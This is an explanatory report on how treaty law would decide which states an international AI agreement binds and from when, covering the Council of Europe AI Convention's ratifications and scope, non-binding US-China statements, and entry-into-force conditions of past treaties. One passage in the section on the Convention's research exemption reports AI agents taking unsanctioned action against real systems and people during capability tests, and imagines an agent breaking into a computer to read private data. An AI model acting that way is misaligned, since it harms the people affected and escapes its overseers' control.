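# Which states an international AI agreement would bind, and from when

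## How a state becomes bound by a treaty

The law of treaties is the part of international law that governs how states make agreements, which states those agreements bind, from what date, and how they end. Most of its rules are in a United Nations treaty, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The same rules would apply to an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Interest in one grew in 2023, when António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, expressed support for an international AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and researchers published drafts such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Such an agreement would bind only the states that consented to it, and only from the date it took effect for each of them.

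Suppose that a dozen governments announce at a summit that they have agreed to restrict the training of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Who owes what, to whom, and from which day? The announcement alone will rarely settle it. An official who wanted to know would have to work through these questions, more or less in order:

1. Is the text a treaty, or a political commitment without legal force?
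2. Which states have consented to be bound by it, and which have only signed?
3. What must happen before it takes effect, and has that happened?
4. Does any state owe anything in the meantime?
5. Towards which of the other parties does each party owe its duties?
6. What changes when a party breaks the treaty or leaves it?
7. Does the treaty affect states that stay outside?
8. Which AI developers must each party control?

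### Training limits and evaluation agreements

Several of the answers depend on what the agreement requires of its parties. A training limit is a duty not to train, or permit anyone to train, an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement that includes such a limit. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what the trained system can do, but they chose computation because it is relatively easy to define and measure. A state with this duty must find out about large training runs on its territory and stop those above the limit. Under the 2025 draft, it must also let the agreement's staff see training data from monitored runs, under restrictions that protect trade secrets and classified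 material.

Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not normally bind a party in relation to acts that took place before the treaty entered into force for that party. A model whose training ended a month before that date would therefore escape the limit. The 2025 agreement partly closes this gap with a separate ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 operations, intended for models that predate the agreement. It treats large modifications as feasible to prevent, but not the use of models that developers have already released openly.

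An evaluation agreement leaves developers free to train models but requires a state to have AI models tested, to share the results with other parties, or to accept another state's tests in place of its own. The tests might measure, for example, a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

If a government holds its developers under a training limit and a rival does not, the first government gives something up and may get little in return, so each party's reason to comply depends on the others. Testing is less fragile because a government that evaluates models learns something about them whatever its rivals do, and it can choose which partners to share the results with.

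### Treaty or political commitment

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed ...", whatever its title. (Spoken agreements can also bind under customary law, though they are hard to prove, according to the American Society of International Law's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*.) Governments often sign texts that they do not mean to be law, and the phrase "governed by international law" excludes these political commitments. A government that drops a political commitment may damage its reputation, but other states have no legal claim against it. Lawyers in the UN's Treaty Section check whether texts that governments submit for registration contain legal obligations as opposed to "mere political commitments". Their *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that the intention to be legally bound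 must be clear on the face of the document.

Some features of a text are evidence that the states agreeing to it intend to be legally bound. Treaties use "shall" for what the parties must do, while declarations more often use "should" or "intend to". Treaties also usually end with final clauses, which cover signature, ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. Without these clauses, a government has no procedure for joining. Registration is also evidence, because Article 102 of the UN Charter obliges member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, so a government that submits a text for registration is treating it as legally binding.

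None of this is decisive, as a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over islands and sea boundaries showed. In December 1990 their foreign ministers, with Saudi Arabia's, signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. One of the three short points in the minutes was that after May 1991 the two sides "may" submit the matter to the International Court of Justice. When Qatar did so, Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said that he had never thought he was committing his country to a binding agreement, and that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty about territory could take effect only after it was enacted as law.

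The International Court of Justice, in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), rejected both arguments. The judges looked at the terms of the minutes and the circumstances in which the ministers drew them up, and found a list of commitments that the two governments had accepted. They did not consider it necessary to ask what either minister had privately intended. Qatar's six-month delay in applying for registration did not help Bahrain, because an unregistered treaty is still binding, although a state cannot invoke it before a UN body. The *Treaty Handbook* also warns that registering a text does not make it a treaty. The vote was 15 to 1. According to the Court's summary of the case, Judge Oda, who dissented, doubted that the documents gave the Court any basis for hearing an application from one side alone, and Judge Valticos, who voted with the majority, found the minutes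 ambiguous.

Ministers at an AI summit could bind their states with a communiqué if it lists specific commitments and nothing in it indicates that the states did not intend to be bound. Governments can avoid this by stating in the text that it creates no legal obligations. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent their state without proof of authority. A technology minister generally needs "full powers", a document from one of those three that authorises the signature. A signature made without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. An AI company that signs does not become a party, because only states and some international organisations have the capacity to conclude treaties.

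### From negotiation to a binding duty

Suppose an imaginary state, Norland, helps to negotiate a limit on AI training. The negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every participating state to agree to the adoption, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule. Adoption does not oblige any state to observe the limit, and states may have to wait before they can sign. For example, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a convention on negotiable cargo documents on 15 December 2025, but planned to open it for signature only in the second half of 2026.

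Norland then signs. In most multilateral treaties this is a "simple signature", meaning one that is subject to ratification. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, it authenticates the text and expresses willingness to continue the process, but does not establish consent to be bound. Norland must now refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (Article 18), but it does not yet have to hold its developers to the limit.

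Signature alone can bind a state if the negotiating states agree that it will. Article 11 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lists the ways to consent: signature, an exchange of instruments, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession, or any other means the states choose. Articles 12 to 15 set out when each one counts as consent. Two governments that wanted to act quickly could bind themselves by signature, or by exchanging letters, as Qatar and Bahrain did in 1987. Binding signature is common in bilateral treaties but rare in multilateral ones, and some constitutions do not allow it. The United Nations' depositary record for the Convention includes a reservation by Costa Rica to Articles 11 and 12, on the ground that its constitutional law allows no consent without ratification by its Legislative Assembly.

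Norland's government next seeks parliament's approval and passes whatever legislation it needs to monitor training runs. In the United States, the Senate must consent to a treaty by a two-thirds majority before it can bind the country, though presidents also conclude executive agreements, which do not need that vote (Mulligan, 2018, *International Law and Agreements*). This distinction is one of American law. Under international law, an executive agreement can also be a treaty, because the name is irrelevant under Article 2.

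Norland ratifies a treaty internationally by depositing an instrument of ratification, a document signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, in which Norland undertakes to observe the treaty. Under Article 16, its consent to be bound normally dates from the deposit, or from exchange or notification if the states have arranged it so. Acceptance and approval are other names for the same step. A vote in parliament is also called "ratification", but it does not bind Norland towards other states, and the *Treaty Handbook* cautions against confusing the two.

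The instrument goes to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original text, receives the ratifications and informs the other states of each one. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties. He generally accepts only treaties of worldwide interest from the General Assembly or UN conferences, and regional treaties from the UN's regional commissions. A treaty limiting AI training that was negotiated among five or six governments would probably need a different depositary, by custom the state that hosted the negotiations.

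A state that never signed can usually join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes a single step. The treaty may restrict when states can accede. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, opens for accession only after it has entered into force.

Norland has now consented, but it may still have no duty to keep to the limit, because the treaty may not be in force. Under Article 2, a state that has consented to be bound is a "contracting State" whether or not the treaty is in force, and it is a "party" once the treaty is in force for it. Article 26 imposes the duty to perform only on parties: "Every treaty in force is binding upon the parties to it".

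| Position | What the state has done | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | Signed, subject to ratification | Not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
| Contracting state, before entry into force | Deposited a ratification or accession | The same, unless entry into force is unduly delayed |
| Party | Consented, and the treaty is in force for it | Everything in the treaty that applies to it |

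Most treaties set their own rule on when they take effect, and Article 24 of the Vienna Convention covers those that do not. Article 84, for example, provided that the Convention itself would enter into force on the thirtieth day after the deposit of the thirty-fifth ratification or accession. The United Kingdom ratified in June 1971 and was a contracting state for eight and a half years before the Convention entered into force. Togo's accession on 28 December 1979 was the thirty-fifth, so the Convention took effect for all thirty-five states on 27 January 1980. Rwanda deposited its accession on 3 January, after the thirty-fifth, so the Convention took effect for Rwanda thirty days after that deposit, on 2 February.

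The depositary record also shows why a list of signatories is a poor guide to which states have obligations. As of April 2026 the Convention had 45 signatories and 118 parties, most of which had acceded without signing. Fifteen of the signatories, including the United States, had never ratified.

### States that never joined the Vienna Convention

The Convention may be of little use for an AI agreement if it binds only its own parties, because the United States, France, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are not among them. The United States signed it on 24 April 1970, but the Senate has not given its consent. The other four do not appear in the depositary record. China acceded on 3 September 1997, with a reservation to Article 66, which allows one party to certain disputes to take the other to the International Court of Justice or to conciliation.

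Most of the rules in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* also bind states that have not joined it, because these rules are customary international law. Customary law consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. The International Trade Centre, on its LegaCarta page, describes the Convention as a codification of custom that binds all states. The US State Department considers only "many of the provisions" to be customary law, a position that a federal appeals court has endorsed, according to the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014).

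The International Court of Justice began its analysis of the Doha minutes, in a case between Qatar and Bahrain, with the definition of a treaty in Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Neither state was then a party to the Convention, but the Court did not discuss this. Bahrain acceded only in September 2025, and Qatar is still not listed as a party.

Many of the Convention's rules are custom, but not all, so a lawyer who relies on custom has to make the case for each rule. This is unlikely to be difficult for the definition of a treaty, the ways of consenting and the duty to perform in good faith. It is harder for procedures that exist only because the Convention created them, such as those in Article 66, which neither the United States nor China has accepted. The European Union would raise a separate difficulty if it joined an AI treaty in its own right, because the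 1969 Convention covers only treaties between states. The 1986 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* was written for treaties involving such organisations, but LegaCarta's entry for it gives no date of entry into force, so the parties would again have to rely on custom.

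## Checking whom the existing AI instruments bind

In late October 2026 the first treaty on artificial intelligence had 21 signatories and was not in force for any of them. It is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the "AI Convention"), which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union but including all EU members. The Council of Europe's members drafted the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but China took no part.

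The AI Convention is a treaty, with duties that each party "shall" perform and a full set of final clauses. The word "framework" means that the principles are general and that states may add more specific instruments later. It does not make the treaty less binding.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Only the EU has ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe's notice. The Dutch government keeps an independent record in its Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. On 23 October 2026, it listed no second ratification and no date of entry into force.

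The United Kingdom and Norway have signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty but not ratified it, and France has done neither. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) announced that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The date looks credible, because the treaty's formula would give that day if the final ratification had come in July 2025, but he wrongly named all three countries among the states that had ratified.

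Accurate sources can also mislead through their labels. The Council of Europe's web page on the treaty lists the EU under "Parties", and the Dutch database puts all 21 signatories in a column headed "Party". The treaty has no parties yet in the Vienna Convention's sense. The EU has consented to be bound, which puts it in the position of a contracting state before entry into force. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had voted by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, to consent to the EU's signature. But the EU had already signed in September 2024, and in 2026 it still needed approval to ratify. When a decision depends on who is bound, the record to use is the Treaty Office's chart of signatures and ratifications, to which the Council of Europe refers readers.

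### When the AI Convention would take effect

Article 30 requires five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, to express their consent to be bound. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

The EU counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. Article 30 opens the treaty to three separate groups: those member states, non-member states that helped to draft it, and the EU. The EU's ratification does not count as ratification by its 27 members, none of which has signed. EU law obliges them to respect agreements that the Union concludes, but under Article 30 the Union is a single signatory.

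| Signatories | Number | Ratified by 23 October 2026 | Towards the five | Towards the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | None | Yes | No |
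| European Union | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

On these figures the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Suppose that Japan, Canada, Norway and Switzerland all ratify during 2027. With the EU they make five, but only Norway and Switzerland are member states, so the treaty does not take effect. Iceland then ratifies on 20 January 2028, becoming the third member state to do so. The three-month waiting period ends on 20 April, and the treaty takes effect on 1 May for all six. If the United Kingdom ratifies on 10 March, its own three months end on 10 June, and it becomes a party on 1 July.

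The treaty always takes effect between three and four months after the qualifying ratification. If that ratification comes in January, the treaty takes effect on 1 May, and if it comes in February, on 1 June. Even if four suitable signatories had all ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027.

A government may sign a treaty before it is ready to ratify it. After North Macedonia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026, its government still had to carry out a pre-ratification analysis and bring national law into line, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

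Neither a state's size nor whether it has an AI industry affects the count. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino, Uruguay and the EU could together bring the treaty into force. It would then bind those five, while the United States would still have only its obligations as a signatory.

China and India cannot currently join the treaty. They did not help draft the text, so they cannot sign it. Article 31 allows other states to accede only after the treaty has entered into force, and only if the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers invites them. The Committee needs the unanimous consent of the existing parties before it can issue an invitation. Australia and Mexico took part in the drafting and can still sign at any time.

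### What a party must do about private companies

Once the AI Convention is in force and a state has become a party, Article 3(1)(a) requires that state to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private bodies acting on their behalf. For example, a company that runs a benefits system under contract to a ministry is covered in the same way as the ministry.

Article 3(1)(b) sets a looser duty for all other private activity, which includes most frontier AI development. Each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this either by applying Chapters II to VI of the treaty to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters cover matters such as transparency, accountability, discrimination, privacy, remedies for people harmed by AI systems, and risk management. Each party must declare its choice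 when it signs the treaty or when it deposits its ratification.

The Dutch database reproduces three declarations. On signature, Norway undertook to apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify them. The EU declared that it would use its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 to apply the chapters to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union. The remaining 18 signatories have made no declaration and have until they ratify to make one.

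The second option can require very little. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the duty to address private-sector risks is binding but does not necessarily require legislation, and a party may rely on administrative and voluntary measures. A government could plausibly point to a voluntary code of conduct that companies had joined, so long as the code dealt with the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Another party could dispute this reading, because the explanatory report is a guide to the text and not an authoritative interpretation. A party may also amend its declaration at any time, and Article 3 gives the other parties no veto. Norway, for example, could move to "other appropriate measures" by notifying the Secretary General.

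Opinions differ on this flexibility. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* quotes the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly as regretting that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the flexibility when his country signed, because it lets states fit the measures to their own legal systems. Both positions are reasonable for a human rights treaty, where a party's main concern is how other governments treat people under their control. The same option would be much more damaging in a limit on AI training, where a state that had passed legislation would have to trust a rival's voluntary pledges.

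The EU's choice is the strictest in practice, but it creates few new duties for developers. The European Commission's proposal for the EU's decision to ratify, reproduced by EU Monitor, provides for implementing the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other applicable EU law. A company that sells a model in Europe already has to comply with that Act. Entry into force would instead change the EU's position towards other parties, which could object under international law if the EU repealed protections it relied on to comply with the treaty. Today they could only complain about its policy.

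The strength of the EU's commitment therefore depends on how well the AI Act works. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI regulation, that the Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers. If he is right, ratifying the AI Convention would not fix these problems.

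### What the AI Convention leaves out

Two exclusions concern security. Under Article 3(2), a party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, although those activities must still be consistent with international law. According to the explanatory report, this exception applies regardless of the type of organisation doing the work, so it covers both an intelligence agency and a company working for it. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty altogether, in wording taken from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

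If an AI company works under contract for a defence ministry, Article 3(1)(a) would bring that work within the treaty because the company acts on behalf of a public authority, but Article 3(4) excludes it. Under the explanatory report, activities involving a model with both civilian and security uses stay in scope insofar as the system is intended for purposes other than national security. Ordinary law enforcement also stays in scope, unless national security interests are at stake.

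The exclusion for research and development matters more for frontier training. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities are done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a new model is development, so the treaty ordinarily would not cover a training run while it is under way, however much computation it uses.

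According to the AI Convention's explanatory report, a system that comes out of exempt research must in principle comply with the Convention once it is available for use, including in its design and development. A regulator could therefore ask after the release how the developer had trained the model, but could not rely on the Convention to stop the training.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a developer uses only internally. Employees might use it to write software or run experiments for months before any customer sees it. Article 3(3) does not define "made available for use". The explanatory report's list of stages in an AI system's life pairs "making the systems available for use" with "supply", and puts that stage before deployment and operation. This suggests that the phrase means giving the system to others, which would leave a purely internal model exempt.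 But an employee who works with a model every day is also using it, and a party could read the phrase to include internal use without contradicting the text.

The exception for risky testing could apply to some recent cases. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the Institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. If an agent broke into a computer and read private data during a test, the test would have had the potential to interfere with the right to privacy, and the exemption should not protect it. This is harder to argue for a test in which a model proves able to help design a weapon but affects nobody outside the laboratory. The exception depends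 on how the developer conducts the test, so a dangerous result is not enough to trigger it.

Under Article 27(2) of the AI Convention, parties that belong to the EU apply EU rules to one another on matters the treaty covers, as long as this is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. They must still apply the treaty in full towards all other parties. If France and Germany both became parties, they would apply the AI Act between themselves, but Japan could hold either of them to the treaty. The rule does not yet apply to anyone, since no EU member has signed. It would also extend to other parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules", which could cover Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein where they apply EU law through the European Economic Area.

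Article 33 lets a federal state make a reservation that limits its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. The treaty still binds the central government. On matters that belong to the constituent states, the central government has to inform them of the relevant provisions, give a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. The United States, Canada and Switzerland could use this clause. Article 34 forbids every other reservation, but the choice in Article 3(1)(b) gives a government much of the freedom it might otherwise seek through a reservation.

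### How much frontier training the AI Convention reaches

At present it reaches none, because it is not in force. Entry into force would not change this much. Nothing in the treaty limits the computation that a developer may use or requires a state to know about large training runs. Three provisions come closest to the agreements that concern this subject:

- Article 16(2)(g) requires parties to have measures that provide for testing "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after significant modification.
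- Article 16(4) requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI.
- Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including on risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector.

Article 16(2)(g) is a first step towards an evaluation agreement, but each party decides when testing is appropriate and what the tests should measure. It does not have to send its results abroad or accept anyone else's. Article 16(4) covers uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it does not cover training. Article 25(2) is potentially the most useful of the three for frontier AI, because the research exemption expressly preserves it. If a party learned of an alarming result in an unreleased model and told the others nothing, they could at least argue that it had breached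 the article. However, the information must concern effects on human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and "as appropriate" gives a government considerable discretion to withhold it.

The location of AI developers further limits the treaty's reach. Schwab and colleagues note that companies build the most capable general-purpose models mostly in the United States and China. They mapped the rules in twenty other jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of the twenty imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but their estimated computation is below the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to define the frontier. Many of the states that could bring the AI Convention into force would therefore have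 no frontier training run to regulate.

Ratification by the United States would matter far more. It would bring the federal government's own AI use under the AI Convention, except for defence and national security. For American developers, the federal government could choose "other appropriate measures" and could use the federal clause. California's Senate Bill 53 imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the federal clause, the AI Convention would not oblige California to keep that law or any other state to copy it.

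The parties to the AI Convention could try to add a training limit later, through a separate protocol or an amendment. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and a protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. Amending the treaty itself would be difficult, because under Article 28 an amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it. Negotiators would also start from a text that leaves out defence, national security and most research, the activities a training limit would most need to cover. A new treaty therefore looks like an easier way to limit training than an extension of this one.

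### Agreements that bind no state

The United States and China have made their recent arrangements on AI without a treaty. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

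Each government gave its own account of what they had agreed, and the accounts differ even on the name. These accounts are weaker evidence of a legal commitment than the minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed in Doha. Unless the two governments also agreed on a text that shows an intention to be bound, neither has a legal duty to report an incident through the channel, and neither could claim a breach of treaty if the other stopped answering. The channel may still be useful, because both governments might have good non-legal reasons to use it in an emergency.

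The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, this time with Vladimir Putin. They issued a joint declaration, whose text appears in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026). Its four points concern reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined oil products, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear war, and none is about AI. The declaration also mostly uses the language of political commitment. For example, the three states "intend" to increase oil production and plan a dialogue on nuclear risks. To be binding, any understanding on AI that Trump and Xi reached privately in Shenzhen would need its own terms showing an intention to create legal obligations.

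The supply-chain declaration by the United States and nine partners, also from November 2026, belongs with these political texts unless its wording shows that the states intended to be legally bound. Its title alone does not determine whether it is binding.

The same applies to the statements that governments issue at AI summits. The best known is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Both the United States and China joined it, though China has no route into the legally binding AI Convention. The explanatory report to the Convention lists the declaration among the "political declarations" that inspired the negotiators, along with two statements by the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies.

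The White House accord of 29 September 2026 differs from all of these because Trump signed it with companies, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies cannot conclude treaties, so the accord creates no obligation between states. It is also voluntary and unenforceable within the United States, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

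Still, the accord involves several companies that train frontier models, and the AI Convention does not currently cover those companies. If the United States ever became a party to the convention, it might offer the accord as one of its voluntary measures for the private sector. Other parties could reasonably object that controls designed for superintelligence do little about discrimination or privacy.

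The next occasion for a new text is the G20 summit, due to take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). The G20 consists of 19 states, including the United States and China, plus the EU and the African Union. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes AI and emerging technologies as one of three main themes on the agenda, with the emphasis on innovation. A binding agreement is unlikely. A White House official said Washington would press the other members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). If the leaders do publish a passage on AI, an official who wants to know whether it binds anyone should first check, as with the other declarations, what the states undertake to do and whether the text gives them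 any way to ratify it.

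## Choosing what must happen before the treaty takes effect

If a summit text provides for ratification, its final clauses will usually also set out what must happen before it binds any state. Negotiators have chosen very different conditions. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect once any fifty states had ratified it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has 179 ratifications but is not in force, because nine states whose ratification it requires have not given it.

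### What Article 24 provides

Under Article 24(1) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that the treaty provides or the negotiating states agree. Without such a provision or agreement, the treaty takes effect under Article 24(2) only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound. A negotiating state is one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, so a government that lost interest after the talks could delay the treaty for all the others.

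Unanimity can work in a small group. The six founders of the European Economic Community required it in the Treaty of Rome in March 1957, and all six had ratified by the end of the year. The default rule of unanimity hardly matters for worldwide treaties. According to the United Nations handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties*, it had never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is hard to achieve.

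A state that consents after the treaty has entered into force is bound from the date of its consent, unless the treaty sets a different date. Most treaties add a short wait. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Russia ratified it on 5 November and, under the convention's thirty-day rule, became a party on 5 December. For the seven months before that, Russia had only the limited duty of a signatory.

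The fourth paragraph of Article 24 also applies a treaty's clauses on consent, entry into force, reservations and the depositary from the moment the states adopt the text, because a clause on entry into force would be useless if it had no effect until the rest of the treaty did. Governments rely on this rule whenever they meet under a treaty that is not yet in force. For example, *Report of the Conference* (2025), from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to oversee the nuclear test ban, records a meeting on 26 September 2025 that the depositary convened under Article XIV of the test ban treaty.

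Most treaties also set a waiting period between the last necessary ratification and entry into force. The United Nations handbook gives a range of thirty days to twelve months. This gives governments time to pass legislation and the depositary time to notify them of the approaching date.

### Counts, named states and shares

Conditions for a treaty's entry into force are mostly of three kinds. A count condition requires a set number of states to ratify, a named-state condition requires particular states to ratify, and a share condition requires ratification by states that together account for a set proportion of something, such as emissions. Many treaties combine these kinds. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, requires a minimum number of the ratifying states to be Council of Europe members.

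| Treaty | Kind | Condition | Opened for signature | In force | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Count | 65 states, then 180 days | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | No single state |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Count | 50 states, then 90 days | 20 September 2017 | 22 January 2021 | No single state |
| High seas treaty | Count | 60 states, then 120 days | 20 September 2023 | 17 January 2026 | No single state |
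| Washington Naval Treaty | Named states | All five signatories: the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan | 6 February 1922 | 17 August 1923 | Any of the five |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Named states and count | The three depositaries (Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States) and 40 others | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | Any of the three |
| Nuclear test ban | Named states | 44 listed states, then 180 days | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | Any of the 44 |
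| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Share and count | 11 states with two thirds of 1986 consumption of the controlled substances | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | States with more than a third of consumption |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | Share and count | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, then 90 days | 16 March 1998 | 16 February 2005 | Industrialised states with more than 45% of those emissions |
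| Paris Agreement (climate) | Share and count | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions, then 30 days | 22 April 2016 | 4 November 2016 | States with more than 45% of emissions |

According to the United Nations handbook, negotiators name states or set shares because they want certain states to be parties from the start: those with the largest interests in the subject, the main funders, or those without which the treaty could not work. This normally delays entry into force, according to the handbook, but the table only partly supports that claim. The Washington treaty, which needed all five of its signatories, took eighteen months to enter into force, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took twenty. The three treaties that required only a set number of states took between two and a little over four years. Nine well-known treaties cannot establish a rule, but naming states seems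 to cause delay mainly when those states do not want the treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this by requiring only three of the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1968 to ratify it before it took effect. Those three had led the negotiations. The other two, France and China, did not join until 1992. If the negotiators had required all five, the treaty might have taken 24 years to come into effect.

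Requiring only a set number of ratifications can sometimes draw in large states, even though small states can meet the requirement without them. Neither the United States nor Russia, which held the two largest stockpiles of chemical weapons, had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention when Hungary became the 65th state to do so on 31 October 1996. Hungary's ratification meant that the convention would take effect 180 days later, with or without the United States. Supporters in the Senate could then argue that the country would have no say in the new inspection body if it stayed out. The Senate consented on 24 April 1997, and the United States deposited its ratification the next day, four days before the convention took effect. The US government had wanted the convention all along, though, so the deadline helped to settle a domestic argument and did not have to change US policy.

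Share conditions can be difficult to apply because someone has to calculate the share. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after states with two thirds of "estimated global consumption" of ozone-depleting chemicals had joined, but the negotiators had not defined the phrase. The Secretary-General, as depositary, would not announce that the protocol was entering into force until the parties supplied information confirming that they met the threshold. They did so before 1 January 1989, the planned date. If the parties had been less cooperative, or their share closer to two thirds, they might have argued over whether they were bound at all.

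Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol avoided arguments over data by specifying which figures would count. Article 25 uses the 1990 emissions that industrialised states had reported by the day the protocol was adopted. Other treaties have used shares of aid or trade. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 required governments responsible for 75 per cent of promised aid to join, and the 2001 cocoa agreement required exporters with 80 per cent of exports and importers with 60 per cent of imports.

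Drafters must also decide which ratifications count toward bringing the treaty into force. Under the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, a ratification by the European Union does not count in addition to those of its member states. A 1984 protocol on funding for air pollution monitoring in Europe counted only ratifications by states within its geographical area, so those of the United States and Canada did not count.

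### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bars each party from carrying out any nuclear explosion and requires it to prevent any anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still marks the treaty "not in force". Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) calls Article XIV, which governs the treaty's entry into force, "probably the most important Article, other than Article I".

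Under Article XIV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. The negotiators listed the states that formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to the IAEA. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a treaty that would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, and these criteria covered all three without singling them out.

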